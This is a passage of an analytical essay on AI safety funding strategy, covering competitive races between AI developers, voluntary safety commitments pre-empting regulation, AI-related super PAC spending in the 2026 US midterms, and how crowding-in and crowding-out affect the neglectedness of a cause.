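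Neither company has committed to a limit. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI had not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI said that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", which helps explain why it wants rivals to accept the same rules.

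A shared limit could work even if b is zero or negative, because each company could agree to slow down only if the others did. It would resemble the rival's guarantee in the race model, which let the leader be more careful without losing. But a company will rely on a rival's promise only if someone can verify it, so the outside evaluators may matter more than the choice of measure. Anthropic has also published figures on how it allocates computing power and oversees its AI agents. If its rivals regularly published the same figures, outsiders could begin to estimate b for safety work instead of for documents.

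### Whether a careful company speeds up the race

The two-company model leaves out a drawback of the race to the top. To influence its rivals, a careful company has to compete with them, and its products and discoveries may push everyone to move faster. Amodei acknowledges this, writing that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Suppose that developers do 100 units of safety work a year and have ten years before AI becomes dangerous, for a total of 1,000 units. A careful new company raises the annual figure to 120 but brings the danger forward by two years, so the total falls to 960. By this measure, the company does more good than harm only if it brings the danger forward by less than 20 months.

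A year of safety work may be much more useful late in the race than early in it. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. On that view, Anthropic did little harm by adding to the race early on. By the same reasoning, any acceleration now is very harmful, and Amodei says that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer of 2026. Karpf points out that Anthropic was by then winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and argues that it should not be the one to decide the pace.

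Anthropic's effect on the pace of AI depends on what would have happened without it. Its founders and staff might have improved OpenAI's models instead, in which case Anthropic sped up AI less than its success suggests. They might also have made OpenAI more careful, in which case Anthropic would deserve less credit for changing its rivals' behaviour. Amodei says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Those sacrifices would count in its favour, but they don't show how fast its rivals would have moved if it had never existed.

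Donors can avoid much of this problem because they don't have to build a frontier model to influence the companies that do. ARC Evals helped start the spread of safety frameworks without selling anything that competed with OpenAI. A grant for published safety methods or for evaluators inside several companies could raise b in the same way, with much less risk of speeding up the race.

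## Political responses: rules forestalled and opponents mobilised

If one developer's safeguards lead its rivals to adopt similar ones, voters and politicians may decide that the industry no longer needs a law. Donors who campaign for a law may prompt AI companies and their investors to pay for a campaign against it. The response coefficient counts only what others give to AI safety, so it leaves out both the law that never passes and the opponents' advertising.

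### Why companies restrain themselves

A company can sometimes prevent a law by voluntarily doing part of what the law would require, as Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argued in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Supporters of a law have to spend time and money organising, lobbying and winning votes. If the company does enough, the law's remaining benefit is no longer worth that time and money.

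Suppose a law against pollution would be worth $30 million to the residents of a town, and winning it would cost them $10 million. If the factory first makes a voluntary cut worth $21 million to them, the law would add only $9 million, so they don't campaign. They end up $1 million better off than if they had campaigned and won, and the factory avoids the stricter rule.

In this example, a donor can do good without any law passing. If the donor's help reduces the residents' costs to $4 million, the factory has to offer a cut worth more than $26 million to prevent a campaign. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence of this in data on toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies reduced their releases when membership rose. But rising membership might also mean that customers cared more about pollution, and companies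 may have been responding to their customers.

The residents benefit only if the factory's owners keep their promise, which they may be tempted to break once the campaign ends. Activists may therefore keep pushing for a law. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models companies that restrain themselves to pre-empt a regulator, and activists who continue boycotts to make regulation more likely.

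### Experiments on voluntary programmes

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the idea on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked people how much they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme and asked again. In different versions of the programme, companies promised to use either 70 or 30 per cent recycled plastic, and either all or half of the companies in the industry joined.

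Fairly modest programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, most strongly when every company joined. Malhotra (2019) reported what this could mean for political outcomes, using simulations:

| Voluntary programme | How often supporters of regulation prevail |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Every company joins, weak standard | 16% |
| Every company joins, strict standard | 4% |

Introducing a weak programme makes far more difference than replacing a weak one with a strict one. Malhotra concluded that industry-wide greenwashing may work, because people care more about how many companies take part than about what the companies do.

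If we treat these percentages as the chance of a law passing, we can work out how good a weak programme must be to make up for the laws it prevents. Let the law be worth 100 and the programme x. Without the programme, the expected value is 68. With it, society gets x for certain and a 16 per cent chance of the remaining 100 − x:

x + 0.16(100 − x) = 68

This gives x = 62, so the programme does more good than harm only if it achieves at least 62 per cent of what the law would have achieved.

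The experiments probably overstate the effect. Participants read about a programme and answered straight away, whereas in real politics campaigners would point out how weak the promises were, and some companies would break them. Participants may also have changed their second answer because they thought the researchers expected it. Voluntary action could also increase support for a law. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, set out both possibilities for practices such as producing cage-free eggs. A practice that companies have already adopted is harder to dismiss as unworkable, and those companies may want a law that makes their rivals adopt it too.

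### Whether AI companies' promises delayed laws or became them

AI companies' safety frameworks closely resemble a weak programme that the whole industry joins, except that each company wrote its own framework and can change it. Malhotra and colleagues' results suggest that such promises could greatly reduce demand for a law.

Some evidence from Britain suggests that companies' voluntary promises delayed binding rules on AI. In February 2024, the government said in its response to a consultation on AI regulation that it would consider binding rules if it wasn't confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. The promises therefore gave ministers a stated reason to wait. But ministers also wanted to attract AI companies and to understand the risks before legislating, so they might have waited anyway.

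In the United States, the promises that companies first made voluntarily in 2023 became a model for legislation, including the framework laws in California and New York. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented a draft Great American AI Act. According to Leicht in *The Flood*, it would create a federal version of the most ambitious state laws and make them easier to enforce.

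But the draft would also override many state laws on AI development, as the industry had long wanted. Prominent safety groups opposed it for that reason, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht regretted their opposition but thought the bill would almost certainly have failed anyway. A law modelled on companies' own documents may also require little of them beyond what they already do.

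By paying outsiders to check companies' promises, donors can make those promises less likely to prevent a law. Malhotra suggests that independent bodies should audit companies and tell the public what they find. People who know that a company's framework is weak are less likely to accept it as a substitute for regulation.

### Money on both sides of the 2026 midterms

Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on that year's American elections by October 2026. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood. Much of the money in this fight went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

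The main group on the other side is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants one federal law to replace state rules on AI. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Its chief rival, Public First, supports candidates who favour stricter rules. Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network. It did not allow the nonprofit to spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

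Two post-election counts disagree about which side spent more:

| Count | For lighter rules | For stricter rules | Groups on the stricter side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gage, to 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million | Safety groups and populist critics of the industry |
| PaidForPolitics, to 11 November | $36.0 million | $26.8 million | Public First's network only |

Gage's figure for stricter rules is higher because it includes groups such as Guardrails Alliance, which draws on tech workers and teachers' unions and wants to make AI money a political liability. The gap on the industry side may arise because Gage's total includes only spending in support of candidates. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* lists $27.9 million spent in support of candidates and $8.2 million spent against them.

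Adding the $8.2 million to Gage's figures gives about $36 million for lighter rules and $44 million for stricter ones, a total of $80 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts spending by crypto and AI super PACs at $250 million, of which crypto accounted for $170 million, leaving the same $80 million for AI. The broad coalition for stricter rules therefore probably spent more on these elections than the industry side, although Public First's network alone spent less.

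Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much larger figure, over $180 million, for political donations by AI companies, executives and investors. But it counts Anthropic as part of the industry, so its total includes money from both sides of the regulation debate.

### Who moved first

Sledge reports that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and that Public First followed months later to counter it. So in this election, the industry side's spending came first and prompted spending for safety.

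Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He didn't want a repeat of 2024, when, in his view, crypto money shaped most candidates' positions on regulation. Eliosoff is only one donor, but his account is better evidence of cause and effect than the order of the launches.

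The start of the wider dispute is harder to date. Campaign Legal Center says the AI industry began spending heavily on politics in late 2024, with a focus on the incoming Trump administration, and that it was copying the crypto industry. But by then philanthropists were funding AI policy fellows in Washington, and safety groups had campaigned for state laws. Leading the Future may have been partly a response to that work.

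### A contest for influence

Economists often model political spending as a contest. In the simplest version, a side's influence is its share of the total:

influence = own spending ÷ spending by both sides

Suppose that safety donors spend $20 million against an industry that spends $100 million, then double their budget:

| Safety donors | Opponents | Safety donors' influence |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $100 million | 17% |
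| $40 million | $100 million | 29% |
| $40 million | $120 million | 25% |
| $40 million | $200 million | 17% |

If the opponents also double their spending, the donors' extra $20 million achieves nothing, but doubling requires the opponents to add $100 million, or $5 for every new safety dollar. If they only match the extra $20 million, safety's influence still rises from 17 to 25 per cent.

When one side spends more, its opponents can offset each extra dollar with less than a dollar of their own. In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, PaidForPolitics counts $15.0 million from the stricter-rules side supporting Alex Bores, the author of a state AI bill, and $8.2 million from the industry side opposing him. To keep that ratio, opponents need to add only about 55 cents for each further dollar spent supporting him. This fits Leicht's warning that opponents can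 defeat concentrated safety spending with a fraction of the money.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher. His supporters had 65 per cent of the influence by the formula, but it counts only money, and Leicht notes that Lasher was the presumptive nominee from the start. The race is therefore weak evidence that the industry's money defeated Bores. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores told Sledge that the spending had drawn attention to AI.

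### Whether opponents keep responding

Opponents face diminishing returns, so they may not find it worthwhile to double their spending. Let V be what complete influence would be worth to them, x the safety donors' spending and y their own. They should stop when one more dollar brings in only a dollar's worth of influence:

V × x ÷ (x + y)² = 1

If $100 million was the opponents' best response to $20 million from safety donors, V must be $720 million. The opponents' best response to $40 million is then about $130 million, which leaves safety donors with 24 per cent of the influence. The donors keep more than half of their gain.

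Opponents might spend more if defeating one candidate frightens others, because a single race can then be worth far more to them than one seat. Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a crypto super PAC network that spent heavily to punish its critics. White argues that much of the crypto groups' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them.

Another reply is that the industry would have spent the money anyway. The industry's early start and the crypto precedent support this, since companies facing possible regulation have a reason to lobby regardless of what philanthropists do. If so, only the money opponents add in response to safety advocacy is a cost of that advocacy, not their original $100 million.

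In 2026 the industry side spent less than its opponents had expected. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that AI super PACs on both sides had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Curi reported that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. Safety donors may have discouraged some spending by making races more expensive, but voters' anger about data centres probably mattered more. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to Gage.

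Leading the Future lost all three competitive general election races it entered. They included the South Carolina Senate race, the biggest general election bet by AI super PACs (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the Republicans Public First backed also lost, so the national swing explains these results better than AI super PAC spending does.

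The industry's response may also come later. Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million unspent and is preparing for 2028. By then, newly rich employees of AI companies may be giving far more to safety campaigns, which could lead the industry's donors to give more too.

Even if neither side gains an advantage, the fight can make politicians avoid the subject. Leicht says congressional leaders are encouraging members not to take a position on AI, and some candidates refuse to discuss AI policy. The contest formula can't capture this effect, because the two sides' shares always add up to 100 per cent.

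Leicht proposes spreading safety money across many groups with different politics, so that opponents have no single target. A conservative group could make a national security case for safety rules, for example, while a left-wing group attacked corporate power. Groups with different aims may oppose each other's bills, but Leicht accepts that risk because nobody yet knows which safety policies are best.

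Campaign finance records could show how strongly each side responds to the other. They give the date and amount of spending in each race, so a researcher could check whether Leading the Future spends more in a district soon after Public First does, and vice versa. But both sides may be drawn to the same close races, so the best evidence would be spending that one side announced before the other had shown interest in the district.

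## Neglectedness as a fixed quantity or as something funders can change

When a foundation's grants lead a ministry to fund a field or discourage another donor from doing so, they change how much money the field receives. Donors who compare causes usually treat that amount as fixed. They call a cause neglected if it receives few resources, and they expect an extra dollar to achieve more there than in a crowded field. Coefficient Giving created the first version of the framework many of them use.

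### How the measure works

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* (2016) defines neglectedness by how many people or dollars are "currently being dedicated to solving the problem". It multiplies neglectedness by scale (the good that solving the whole problem would do) and solvability (the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve).

Suppose solving a problem would be worth $10 billion and doubling its budget would solve 1 per cent of it. If the budget is $10 million, an extra $10 million does $100 million of good, or $10 for each extra dollar. If the budget is already $100 million, doing the same amount of good costs an extra $100 million, so each extra dollar does $1 of good.

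The example assumes logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of resources achieves the same amount. If R is the resources already there, and k combines the problem's scale and solvability, then:

value of an extra dollar = k/R

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* explains why research might follow this pattern. Imagine a field with ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable. If researchers start with the cheapest, they solve the first ten for $10 million, the first twenty for $110 million and all thirty for $1.11 billion. Each roughly tenfold increase in total spending solves ten more problems.

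The pattern roughly holds even if researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. Cotton-Barratt simulated a field of 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last. When total resources rose from 200 units to 1,000, the value of an extra unit fell to about a quarter, close to the fifth that the formula predicts. When resources doubled again, the value fell by a factor of about 1.4 instead of the predicted 2, because few problems were left. Cotton-Barratt warns that the rule can fail near the beginning or end of a field.

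80,000 Hours scores a field's neglectedness by the resources it receives, subtracting two points for each tenfold increase. A field with $10 million a year scores 8 and one with $1 billion scores 4. AI safety received about $9 million in 2017 and could receive about $1.85 billion from philanthropists in 2026, so its score has dropped from about 8 to below 4. If the scale is taken literally, an extra dollar now achieves about a two-hundredth of what it did then. But the two totals cover different things, and k has probably risen, since researchers in 2017 had no highly capable models to experiment on.

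### When other payers respond

The formula k/R counts only the donor's own dollar. If that dollar also moves r outside dollars into the field, and those dollars are equally useful there and would have achieved nothing elsewhere, its value becomes:

(1 + r)k/R

A less neglected field can then be the better choice. In this example, k is 100 million units of good for both fields:

| Field | Resources | k/R | r | (1 + r)k/R |
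|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | $50 million | 2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Larger | $100 million | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The larger field comes out ahead because a donor there attracts outside money, while a donor in the smaller field displaces it. But outside money would usually do some good elsewhere. If each outside dollar would do 0.8 units of good elsewhere, the fuller formula, v + r(w − a), gives 1.4 for the smaller field and 1.1 for the larger one. The larger field comes out ahead only if each outside dollar would do less than 0.5 units of good elsewhere.

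Crowding in of this size can change the order of two fields with similar budgets, but not of two with very different ones. 80,000 Hours compares global health, which receives about $300 billion a year, with efforts against factory farming, which receive less than $100 million, and no plausible r would close that gap. Crowding out can change the ranking more, because an r close to −1 can make a donation almost worthless however small the field is. 80,000 Hours leaves r out of its formula for neglectedness, but it does advise people to ask how likely it is that someone else would step in if they didn't, which is a question about r.

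### Today's resources or the eventual total

Mosquito nets wear out, so a donor who buys them should look at how many other people are buying them in the same couple of years. A malaria vaccine needs inventing only once, so R should include everything ever spent on the research, according to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*. Finding a reliable way to align AI systems is more like inventing a vaccine, while monitoring a company's AI agents is more like supplying nets.

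Future money counts too. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, takes R to be the total that a problem will receive before anyone needs the solution. Forecasts of growth can therefore change which field looks neglected:

| Field | This year | Later years | Total over 3 years | Total over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | $100 million | Rises by $100 million a year, to $1 billion | $600 million | $5.5 billion |
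| Small and steady | $100 million | No change | $300 million | $1 billion |
| Larger and steady | $400 million | No change | $1.2 billion | $4 billion |

The growing field looks as neglected today as the small, steady one, but over ten years it receives the most money of the three. If the problem will be decided within three years, the growing field receives only half as much as the larger field. Today's spending is therefore a better guide to neglectedness when the problem will be decided soon.

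AI safety resembles the growing field. Philanthropists had given it less than $5 billion by mid-2026, and new wealth could add as much every year. If that happens and the most important problems are decided in three years, total giving will reach about $20 billion by then. An extra dollar would be worth about a quarter as much as if the total stayed at $5 billion.

That calculation assumes the money is coming anyway. Cotton-Barratt also considered the opposite extreme, in which a field grows only because of the work already done in it, so that 1 per cent more work now means 1 per cent more at every later date. Suppose that a field has received $100 million so far and its total will eventually reach $1 billion. An extra $1 million is 1 per cent of the money so far, so it raises the eventual total by $10 million. This makes r equal to 9, and the value of an extra dollar is:

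(1 + 9)k ÷ $1 billion = k ÷ $100 million

The future money cancels out, so only past resources matter. If the growth was coming anyway, r is 0 and the dollar is worth k ÷ $1 billion, a tenth as much. A forecast of rapid growth therefore means a donation is worth less if the donor can't influence that growth, but it is no reason for a donor whose work causes the growth to stay away.

Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two extremes. Even a weak response would matter. If 1 per cent more early work raised the remaining $900 million by only 0.1 per cent, r would be 0.9 and the dollar would be worth nearly twice as much as with no response. But such a small change in a large future budget is very hard to detect, so a donor could easily assume the effect without being able to check it.

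### What early work is good for

Some kinds of work are much more useful than others when done early. Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that research on a specific danger, done decades ahead, could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Early researchers might choose the wrong danger or the wrong method, or do by hand what later tools would make easy. Mainstream scientists might have done the work anyway.

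Ord thought that early work could be worth ten times as much as later work if it set a better direction or helped the field grow. Correcting a mistaken plan saves more effort before hundreds of people have followed it. An hour spent recruiting early on might lead to a hundred hours of work later, because recruits bring in more recruits. Ord also made an exception for early research that makes a subject respectable enough to attract mainstream academics. Its main value would be the later research it drew in, and many early donors had the same hope for AI safety.

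These arguments depended on having plenty of time. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while leading AI researchers gave even odds by 2050. If the crucial decisions come within a few years, a student who starts a doctorate now may finish too late, and recruiting loses much of its advantage over direct research. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord now argues that nobody should be confident about when such AI will arrive, and that this uncertainty should shape the whole field's mix of work.

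Cotton-Barratt saw a stronger case for early research, because only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives soon. A danger that arrives later will have more money and more people working on it. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Their median answers were that the early case was 0.22 times as likely, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later case would receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these gives:

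0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Direct research for the early case was therefore about three times as valuable. When Cotton-Barratt assumed that work today causes future work, preparing for the later case was about 1.5 times as valuable. Each median came from only five to eight guesses, and the guesses for the resource ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30. But the comparison supports aiming direct research at AI that comes soon and field-building at AI that comes later. The early case now looks much more likely than those colleagues thought in 2015, which strengthens the argument for direct research.

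### Neglect as a lever

A funder could also choose a neglected field because it hopes to end the neglect. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Governments, universities, companies or other donors will put in more once early work exists.
2. The early funder can cause this response, and doesn't merely come before it.
3. The effort that arrives is good enough to be worth more than what it would otherwise have gone to.

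If all three are true, the later budgets may be worth more than anything the early grants paid for directly.

A grant may not draw outsiders into a field if they had a good reason to stay away, such as a lack of useful work to do. *A public choice take on effective altruism* distinguishes fields neglected because nobody can make progress from fields neglected because solving the problem earns too little money. Pandemic preparedness is neglected for the second reason, since its benefit to society is much larger than the profit. The first reason may partly explain the neglect of research into ageing. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the field receives little money partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard.

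AI safety was neglected partly because safety research is close to a public good, so markets provide too little of it, and partly because many academics and officials could reasonably wait until there were capable systems to study. Progress in AI removed the second reason, and would have done so without any grants.

It also matters whether outsiders neglect a problem because they don't know about it or because they don't care about it. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld 2020) lists several meanings of the word, including that a donor cares about a cause much more than the rest of society does. 80,000 Hours thinks this is true of the interests of future generations. A few good research results can show a ministry that a problem is real and that scientists can work on it, but they are much less likely to change how much the ministry values people who haven't been born.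 Spending is therefore less likely to draw in other funders when neglect comes from indifference. This kind of neglect is also the least likely to disappear on its own, so a donor who shares the unusual concern can expect R to stay low.

For AI safety, the weakest premise is that early funders cause the response, because the technology itself gave everyone a reason to spend more. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that the number of interpretability papers rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. But companies and academics had their own reasons to look inside language models once those models worked well, so early grants may not have caused the rise. A better test would compare topics that became equally promising after ChatGPT, some with early grants and some without. If the topics with early grants grew no faster, the grants probably didn't cause the growth.

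The main objection to the third premise is that the added effort may be low quality. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, grew partly out of safety research. The same dataset shows papers on RLHF rising from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. That number grew because RLHF had become a standard way to build useful products, so it is a poor measure of how much safety research outsiders added.

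If an outside dollar does a fraction q of the good that the funder's own dollar does, the formula becomes (1 + qr)k/R. When r is 2, lowering q from 1 to 0.2 reduces the multiplier, 1 + qr, from 3 to 1.4. Money that speeds up the development of dangerous systems would make q negative. Fast growth can also damage a field from within. Ord warned that it might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

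Weak work also has a less obvious effect on R. If $900 million of a $1 billion field is relabelled work, only $100 million is real effort and the field is still neglected. A donor who leaves because of the $1 billion total leaves too soon. 80,000 Hours tries to avoid a related error by counting only work aimed directly at a problem and allowing for everything else when it estimates solvability. That doesn't help when relabelled work is described as aimed directly at the problem.

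If early funding draws in other money, the field becomes less neglected and the early funder's next dollar achieves less. *A public choice take on effective altruism* points out that this is a problem for a movement with its own institutions and careers, because the people who made a cause popular may not want to leave it. Coefficient Giving has kept expanding its AI safety grants even as other money has arrived. That could still be the right decision, since a dollar can achieve much less than it once did and still achieve more than it would in other causes. But a funder that entered because the field was neglected should be able to say how much outside spending would make it leave.

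### How well neglectedness predicts the value of a dollar

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the framework's terms cancel. Solvability divides by the percentage increase in resources and neglectedness multiplies by it, so the existing budget drops out, leaving only the good done per dollar. 80,000 Hours accepts this, but splits up the calculation because the parts are easier to estimate separately. A small budget therefore predicts a high value per dollar only if neglected problems are about as solvable as crowded ones.

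Neglected fields might not be better places to give. Suppose every other donor had the same aims and information as you. They would move their money to whichever field had the highest k/R until k/R was equal across all funded fields. A field with ten times the money would then have ten times the k, so neglectedness wouldn't help you choose between them. Charity as a whole is nowhere near this point, but choices within AI safety may be closer to it. A topic that a few dozen well-informed grantmakers have all seen and passed over is less likely to be an unusually good opportunity than a cause most donors have never heard of.

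*Against neglectedness* also argues that work on some problems does almost no good until it is finished. A half-developed vaccine protects nobody, so each dollar spent developing one may matter equally. This objection is weaker when the cost of a solution is uncertain. The cost might be equally likely to fall between $10 million and $100 million, $100 million and $1 billion, or $1 billion and $10 billion. If so, an extra dollar in the lowest band is about ten times as likely to complete the solution as one in the middle band. As Cotton-Barratt argues, expected returns can diminish even when the result is all or nothing.

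A better reason to doubt the measure in tiny fields is that the first people to work on a problem have no earlier research to build on. Saulius Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, had thought it an advantage that almost nobody worked on the welfare of baitfish or of rodents fed to pet snakes, but came to see that it was also a disadvantage for this reason. 80,000 Hours agrees that returns can increase as more people join an issue, while fewer than 100 people work on it. AI safety passed that size years ago, but new topics within it often start with two or three people.

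Other evidence supports diminishing returns in general. Expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money, according to 80,000 Hours, while the cheapest programmes open to donors now cost about $3,000 per life. Large funders had already taken the best opportunities. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, found roughly logarithmic patterns in data on drug approvals and the history of research. 80,000 Hours also cites studies showing that continuing to shrink computer chips takes ever more researchers. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because each proportional improvement in a chip now adds far more computing power than the last one.

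Returns could diminish and still not follow k/R. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled how quickly donors should spend on making human-level AI safe. They assumed that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. With their other assumptions fixed, changing the amount of money donors start with gives these results:

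| Starting money | Chance of success | Gain per extra $1 billion since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 3.1% | – |
| $40 million | 4.4% | 36 percentage points |
| $400 million | 9.2% | 13 percentage points |
| $4 billion | 31.7% | 6 percentage points |
| $40 billion | 66.8% | 1 percentage point |

If returns were logarithmic, each tenfold rise in money would add the same amount to the chance of success, and the last column would fall tenfold from row to row. Between $40 million and $4 billion, it falls by a factor of only two to three at each step. An extra dollar still does more when there is less money, but the difference is much smaller than k/R implies. The inputs are guesses, and Cook and Corlouer say they modelled other people's research poorly, so the table is better evidence about the effect of an S-shaped curve than about AI.

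The measure can also mislead when it covers too broad a field, as *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* points out. A donor who rejects AI safety because it receives over $1 billion a year could miss a conservative policy group that the field's largest funder won't support. Donors can just as easily define a field too narrowly, which makes almost any project look neglected.

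Money and people may also need separate measures. A commenter on *Against neglectedness*, apparently from 80,000 Hours, suggested combining them like this:

effective resources = √(money × people)

If the good done rises with the logarithm of effective resources, the value of an extra dollar depends only on how much money the field has, and the value of an extra researcher only on how many researchers it has. More money makes each researcher more productive, but it also makes extra work less valuable, and the two effects cancel. If the field's money has tripled in a year, as Coefficient Giving's commitments roughly have, while its workforce has grown by a fifth, an extra dollar has lost two-thirds of its value and an extra researcher only a sixth. 80,000 Hours advises scoring a field by whichever resource makes it look more crowded, which would lead a researcher choosing a career to greatly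 underestimate how much AI safety needs people.
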